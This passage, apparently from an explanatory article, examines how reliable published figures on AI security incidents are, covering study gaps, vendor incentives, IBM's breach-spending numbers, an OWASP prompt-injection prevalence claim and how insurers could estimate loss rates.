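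The study also leaves out several leading AI developers because they aren't listed on a stock market. The researchers emailed companies to ask for corrections and missing documents, but only 16 of the 173 that received the message replied. Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the work and reviewed its design. Saeri and colleagues say the bank did not influence the data or how they were interpreted. They also say that some companies in the sample fund their research groups.

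### Who benefits from a high number

Most of the organisations that publish these figures sell something a worried reader might buy. IBM, Verizon and Accenture sell security products and services, and Collard works for KnowBe4, which sells security training. This doesn't make their data false, and Verizon's report is unusually open about uncertainty and uses charts designed to show it. Commercial interest probably has less effect on the accuracy of the data than on what a company measures and which results it puts in its headlines.

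IBM's two figures on security spending, for example, cover different groups of organisations. IBM says that 64% planned to increase spending after a breach, while 85% plan to after learning about the cyber capabilities of advanced AI models. The 64% comes from the full study of 602 organisations. The 85% comes from a follow-up that 456 of them answered, and ComplexDiscovery notes that it covers only the roughly 356 that already knew about those models. So the 85% represents about 303 organisations, or half of the original 602. Some of the others may also have planned to spend more, but the follow-up can't show that the share rose from 64% to 85%.

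According to Collard, OWASP reports that prompt injection appears in 73% of AI deployments examined in security audits. Even if that is right, the figure covers only systems that somebody chose to audit, and it measures weaknesses that auditors found. A company could have such a weakness for years without an attacker ever using it.

Insurers have a different incentive, because they lose money if their premiums are too low and customers if they are too high. They also know how many policies they have sold, a denominator that incident databases lack. Their claims records would still miss attacks that victims never noticed or chose not to report. But if insurers recorded whether each policyholder used AI and whether each claim involved an attack on it, they could calculate a yearly rate of reported losses.
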